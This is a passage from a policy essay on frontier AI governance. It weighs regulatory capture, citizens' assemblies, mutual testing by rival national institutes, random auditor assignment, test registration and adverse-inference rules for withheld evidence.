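These counts measure interviewees' perceptions, not how often each channel works. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels, which probably made some answers more likely. The researchers also did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues' later *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) used news articles instead of interviews. It found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is also biased, because journalists are more likely to report a lobbying fight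 than a quiet agreement.

The usual reply to the entrenchment charge is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have provisions that apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the extra burden. For companies above that threshold, the direct cost of evidence can be small relative to revenue. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about 0.4% of $500 million.

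A prove-safety rule would also affect the leaders first. A company with a weaker model can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while the company with the most capable model has to show that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy. The leader could gain the advantage once the regulator accepts its safety case, particularly if the regulator treats the leader's methods as the only acceptable ones. The regulator could reduce that risk by specifying what developers must show and letting them choose how to show it.

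Opponents of central regulation also worry that large companies will turn the rules to their advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that large technology firms have often done this with existing rules, without needing new ones. It could also happen under a prove-danger rule, because a large developer can afford years of litigation over whether its model is dangerous, while a small one may have to settle.

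### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators whom AI companies engage cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

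She compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so each will stay if he trusts the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead a country gets by racing on alone.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. A trusted witness could raise its confidence above that level without any power to punish. But if a government thinks that racing while its rival slows down is worth 5, it will race even if a witness makes it certain of its rival's restraint. Landemore's argument therefore depends on how much governments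 value a lead, and some may value it a great deal.

An assembly seems well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept. Barten would leave that decision to the institutes, and the UK committee would leave it to ministers. But an assembly cannot run a biology trial or search a model's records, so it would depend on evaluators for its evidence, and whoever prepares its briefings would have considerable influence. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, describes a different council, in which 100 randomly chosen Americans would select documents that set out how models should behave. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, probably with CAISI in a central role. Members would be free to choose, but only after months of instruction from some of the parties with the most at stake.

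Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes an encouraging precedent from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city debated whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. It set up a review board of ordinary citizens, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards close to those that scientists had recommended the year before. That result may show that laypeople can master a technical dispute, or that the scientists had already framed it.

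The city also had powers that a world assembly would lack. It could refuse permission for a laboratory within its borders, and it suspended the riskier experiments while the board deliberated. Months of hearings are much easier to accept when the dangerous work has stopped. If the assembly's decision did not bind governments, a rule requiring proof of danger would leave the models running while members heard evidence.

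### When each state judges its rivals

Under a treaty, a national institute may be harsh on foreign developers as well as lenient on domestic ones. In September 2025, for instance, CAISI published an evaluation that found security shortcomings in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The findings may well be correct, and researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. They could not do that with a model whose weights are private.

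Mutual testing, in which a rival's institute also examines each model, is the obvious remedy. How well it works depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that an institute misses 40% of dangerous models from its own country and wrongly condemns 2% of safe ones, while the rival institute misses 5% and wrongly condemns 40%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for halting a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
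|---|---|---|
| The home institute decides alone | 40% | 2% |
| Either institute can order a halt | 2% | 41% |
| Both must find danger | 43% | 1% |
| A neutral institute with a 10% error rate decides if they disagree | 6% | 5% |

Adding a rival therefore does little good without a way to settle disagreements. The rival changes almost nothing unless it can order a halt on its own, and that power would also let it block its competitor's safe models. The neutral institute makes the biggest difference, although real bias would probably vary with the model's commercial importance.

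It would be hard to find a neutral institute and even harder to give it access. METR may not see model architecture even at a company that invited it in, so an American developer is unlikely to show more to evaluators from China. As a compromise, the rival institute could write some of the tests and the neutral institute could run them in a secure facility, so neither government would have to give its rival a model. The neutral institute could also keep the questions secret until the test so that the developer could not train for them.

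### Remedies within one country

Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor. Anthropic has proposed something similar, a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Good evidence for the idea comes from outside AI, in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

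The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not account for all of the improvement. AI also has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had. If only five organisations can evaluate a frontier model and three of them have worked for its developer, only two remain for random assignment. A central fund to pay evaluators might help sooner, because it would remove the developer's control over payment even where there are few evaluators to choose from. Governments could finance it with a levy on all large developers.

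Requiring developers to register important tests before running them would deal with selective evidence. If a developer ran a test ten times and submitted one result, the regulator would know about the other nine runs and could ask for their results. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a company gains nothing from seeing its results privately as long as it can prove what they are and the regulator can observe how long the research lasted. A register would give the regulator roughly that information.

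A prove-danger rule needs a remedy for missing evidence. American courts sometimes let a jury infer that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. A treaty could let evaluators assume the worst about anything a developer refuses to show them. If the developer withheld the logs from a hacking test, for example, evaluators could assume that the model had succeeded at the hacking. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate, although the treaty would need an exception for requests that go well beyond what the test requires.

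Publishing reasons would make developers' remaining influence easier to see. Under a prove-safety rule, a regulator could publish its reasons for every approval, including what the developer had asked it to leave out. Under a prove-danger rule, a captured regulator usually lets an investigation end quietly, and regulators rarely explain why they did nothing. Evaluators would therefore have to be required to publish their reasons when they close a case without a finding, and to list any access they requested but did not receive.
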